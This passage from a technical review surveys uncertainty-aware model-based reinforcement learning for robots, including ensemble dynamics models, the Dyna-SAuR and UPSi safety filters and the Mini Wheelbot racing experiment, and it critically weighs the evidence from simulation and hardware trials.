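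They then compared planners that used the same model, trained on data from all parts of the maze. Over 50 runs, the agent reached the goal 58% of the time with PETS and up to 96% of the time with a penalty on predicted noise. A larger penalty made the agent so cautious that it moved only slowly. The improvement is too large to be chance, but the comparison does not test whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps. The model had enough data everywhere, so nearly all its uncertainty was noise, and a penalty on total uncertainty would probably have worked about as well.

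In the second task, the running robot HalfCheetah received noisy commands only above a certain speed. Without a noise penalty, it accelerated, became unstable and ended up slower than it did with the penalty. It also hit a simulated low ceiling far less often with the limit on $P_t$ than with PETS. In the other two tasks, a robot arm moved a box and a four-legged robot leaned over a fragile object. The arm learned to slide the box through the noisy area instead of lifting it, and dropped it in fewer than 20% of 100 runs. The four-legged robot almost always avoided the object but reached its targets less accurately. Both robots planned with noisy copies of the simulator instead of a learned model, so neither test involved epistemic uncertainty.

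### Separated and total uncertainty on a simulated car

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, included an agent that explores by total uncertainty in their comparison, which BridgeMaze did not. Working at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, they used a detailed simulator of a Land Rover and added noise to its measured speeds and turning rate. The car collected data in 30-second drives on open ground, with a five-member ensemble as its dynamics model.

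One version of the car sought disagreement, measured by a Jensen-Rényi divergence. If all $B$ members predict the same variance $\sigma^2$ for a single state variable, this is

$$D = -\log\left(\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{-(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2/4\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is 0.005 in state A, where nearly all the uncertainty is noise, and 1.61 in state B, where nearly all of it is disagreement among ensemble members. Another version drew one next state from each member and was directed to places where the draws differed, which gives the two states similar scores.

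Kim and colleagues tested the resulting models on a simulated race track with eight curves. The car that had sought disagreement completed the most laps and improved steadily over 300 drives. The car that had sought total uncertainty improved at first but got worse after 100 drives. Kim and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting data on ordinary driving. A third version, which sought disagreement but looked only one step ahead, never completed a lap.

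This is fairly direct evidence that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps exploration. However, all versions ran with one fixed random seed. A score based on five random draws is also much less precise than a closed formula, and that imprecision alone could have harmed exploration.

For driving after training, Kim and colleagues penalised total uncertainty, including noise. They compared four planners on a simulated off-road course:

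| Planner | Penalty on total uncertainty | Average roll rate (rad/s) | Highest roll rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 0.28 | 2.46 |
| Naive | Proportional | 0.33 | 2.06 |
| Hybrid | Proportional, plus a large one above a threshold | 0.21 | 1.56 |
| Conservative | Only a large one, above a low threshold | 0.14 | 1.60 |

The neutral planner drove over high bumps and overturned the car. The naive planner avoided some of them but still drove over the largest. The hybrid planner slowed down there and took a detour. Both studies thus use the two uncertainties separately for exploration and recombine them for safety.

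### Learning a safety filter with Dyna-SAuR

A safety filter is a second policy or planner that changes any proposed action that may lead to a failure. It has to look ahead because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, if the delivery robot is rolling towards a staircase too fast to stop, no command can prevent the fall. A state is called viable if some policy can, with high probability, keep the robot from failing for a chosen number of steps. The filter should allow only actions that lead to viable states.

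Engineers usually build such filters from equations of motion, which takes expert knowledge and becomes difficult for complex robots. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learn the filter from an ensemble instead. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only some initial data and a definition of failure. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Train a probabilistic ensemble on all the data so far.
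2. Train a filter policy on Infoprop rollouts. Entering a region where the model is too uncertain counts as a failure, just as falling over does.
3. Test the filter in the model, and continue training until it stops improving.
4. Train a second policy on the actual task, using both the model and the environment. The filter corrects its actions, and the policy loses reward in proportion to the size of each correction.
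5. Add the new data and start again. The region where the model is certain grows, so the next filter can allow more.

In each state, the filter outputs a vector $u$ of length less than 1, which divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. An action $a$ is allowed if

$$w^\top a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert_2}, \qquad b = \left(2\lVert u \rVert_2 - 1\right)\lVert w \rVert_1$$

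Suppose a robot has one motor, with commands from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). If $u = -0.25$, the filter allows commands up to 0.5, so it reduces a proposed 0.9 to 0.5. If $u = -0.75$, it allows only commands of −0.5 or below, so the robot must reverse. A longer $u$ forbids more commands, so the training procedure penalises its length to keep the filter from being needlessly strict.

The filter policy earns a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and certain. A failure ends the rollout with a reward of $-1/(1-\gamma)$, or −100 at a discount of 0.99. The value $Q$ of a state then gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps until failure:

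$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1 - (1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}\right)$$

At this discount, a value of 0 means an expected time of at least 69 steps. The bound holds in the environment only if the value estimate and the model are accurate.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on two tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one, a cart must balance a pole while moving to a goal near the limit of its track. The other uses MuJoCo's two-legged walker, which has 17 state variables. They compared the method with PPO-Lagrangian, which limits the average number of failures, with DH-RL, which learns a filter by acting in a simulator, and with Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety mechanism.

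Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the three methods it was compared with, and it failed at most once per seed on the cart task. Among the methods with a safety mechanism, it earned the most reward on the cart task and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety mechanism, earned more than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. Eisele and colleagues started counting failures only after an initial period of data collection, which would carry its own risks on a physical robot.

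The comparison with Infoprop-Dyna is the most informative because both methods started from the same data and used the same kind of model. It shows that the filter prevents failures, but not how many of those failures the rule against uncertain regions prevents. The ablations on the cart task kept this rule and changed the form of the filter's output, the penalty on strictness and the starting states. On the walker, the reward stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that the method does not expand the certain region efficiently when the state has many dimensions.

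Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 overview that Dyna-SAuR offers no rigorous guarantee, because it learns the filter from samples. If the ensemble members share an error, the filter may approve an action that leads to a fall. The filter can also miss disagreement between members where they predict very little noise, because the information loss that Infoprop measures stays low there.

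### Computing every reachable state with UPSi

UPSi, a safety filter from the same research group, searches for a safe plan before each action (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*). If it finds one, it changes the proposed action as little as possible. Every state the robot might reach under the plan must be safe, the model's uncertainty must stay low throughout, and the plan must end in a region where the robot can remain safe indefinitely.

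UPSi encloses the states that the robot might reach in an ellipsoid around the predicted trajectory. With one state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval whose half-width $\rho$ grows according to

$$\rho_{n+1} = |F_n|\,\rho_n + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma_n + e_n$$

Here $F_n$ is the factor by which the dynamics stretch a small deviation, $\bar\sigma_n$ is the fused noise estimate from Infoprop, and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is the largest possible noise, measured in standard deviations. The last term, $e_n$, allows for the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics as linear. In the long hall, with noise of at most three standard deviations, the interval extends 8.5 metres either side of the prediction after 20 commands. It is this wide because it allows for the worst noise at every step.

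The interval accounts only for noise, so UPSi uses a separate test to keep the robot away from states where epistemic uncertainty is high. The test uses Infoprop's weight $K$, which is the noise variance divided by the total variance. UPSi averages $K$ over the state variables and requires the average to exceed a threshold. $K$ falls when the ensemble members predict less noise but still disagree, so the test detects a case that Infoprop's information loss does not. However, in a nearly noiseless environment, it may also reject predictions when the members differ by only a few millimetres.

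Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every reachable state if several assumptions hold. The proof uses Infoprop's two assumptions within the certain region, that no ensemble member underestimates the noise and that the model is unbiased. The noise must also have a known limit, and the dynamics must be smooth, with known bounds on their curvature and on how fast the noise varies. Because of the smoothness condition, the proof does not cover a foot striking the floor. Safe operation also requires an initial controller that can already keep the robot safe near its starting states.

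A test of the theorem used a simulated cart and pole with known constants and a model trained on 30,000 rollouts. The ellipsoids contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. This confirms the calculation under favourable conditions but does not test the assumptions where data are scarce.

The version used for learning drops the guarantee. It adds up noise as if it were independent at each step, which reduces the interval's half-width in the hall to 1.9 metres. If the robot moves 1.2 metres per command, it ends up 4 metres from the prediction, outside this interval. A threshold above 0.5 on the weight $K$ would keep the robot out of the hall.

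In simulations of a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone, with eight seeds each, UPSi broke fewer constraints than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter. It earned about as much reward as MBPO, which has no filter. The difference in safety between UPSi and XMPSC was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the difference to XMPSC's lack of protection against model exploitation. They note that UPSi's optimisation is still too slow for use on hardware.

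### Racing a physical robot

The same group has tested Infoprop-Dyna on a physical robot, without a safety filter. In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used it to train the Mini Wheelbot, a small self-balancing unicycle robot, to race around a track. The robot has no steering mechanism and turns through gyroscopic effects and contact with the ground. This makes its motion hard to model, and small differences in motor commands can quickly lead to very different behaviour.

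Training began with about a minute of data, collected while a person drove the robot with a joystick through an existing controller. The robot then drove with its learned policy while a computing cluster retrained the ensemble and the policy on the new data. The true state was not directly available, so the ensemble predicted the next estimated state from a short history of estimates and commands. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real-world experience and reached its best performance after eleven.

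| Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick with existing controller | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Learned policy | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The learned policy also stayed closer to the centre of the track and slipped in a controlled way through fast corners, which is hard to reproduce in a physics simulator. In their overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues say the result substantially outperforms a nonlinear model predictive controller. But the baseline was an approximate version of such a controller, with a person steering, and nobody had designed a controller for this race before. The joystick drives also supplied the safe initial data, so the driver was probably not trying to go as fast as possible.

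Subhasish and colleagues report a single training run on one track and do not count the crashes. They also did not train a policy without Infoprop, so the result does not show how much the uncertainty handling contributed. *The Mini Wheelbot* (Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe, 2025) describes a robot that was built for learning experiments and can reset itself, which makes a failure a much smaller setback than it would be for a larger machine.

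MACURA, Infoprop, Dyna-SAuR, UPSi and the Wheelbot experiment all come from one institute at RWTH Aachen University. PETSUS and the Land Rover experiments come from other groups, but their published measurements are from simulators. Kim and colleagues say they also transferred their method to physical off-road vehicles, but their paper includes no measurements from those vehicles. Chenhao Li, Andreas Krause and Marco Hutter reported in 2025 that an uncertainty-aware world model made offline model-based learning work on real robots.

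In 2025, Junwon Seo and colleagues tested a safety filter for robots with cameras, in simulation and on a physical robot arm. The filter uses a latent dynamics model to steer the robot away from known failures and from situations where the model's epistemic uncertainty is high. Latent disagreement can fall during a rollout while the error grows, so such filters need particular care when they look many steps ahead.

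### How much a few hardware trials can show

A single successful run shows that a method can work despite real friction, delays and imperfect sensors, which a simulator may leave out. But it is little evidence of reliability, since a method that succeeds only 5% of the time could also succeed on a single attempt. The laps within a run are not separate trials of the training method, because they all depend on the same data and robot.

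Showing that a robot is safe takes many trials. Ten independent trials without a failure establish, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. Researchers would need about 430 trials with an uncertainty estimate and another 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the estimate halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%.
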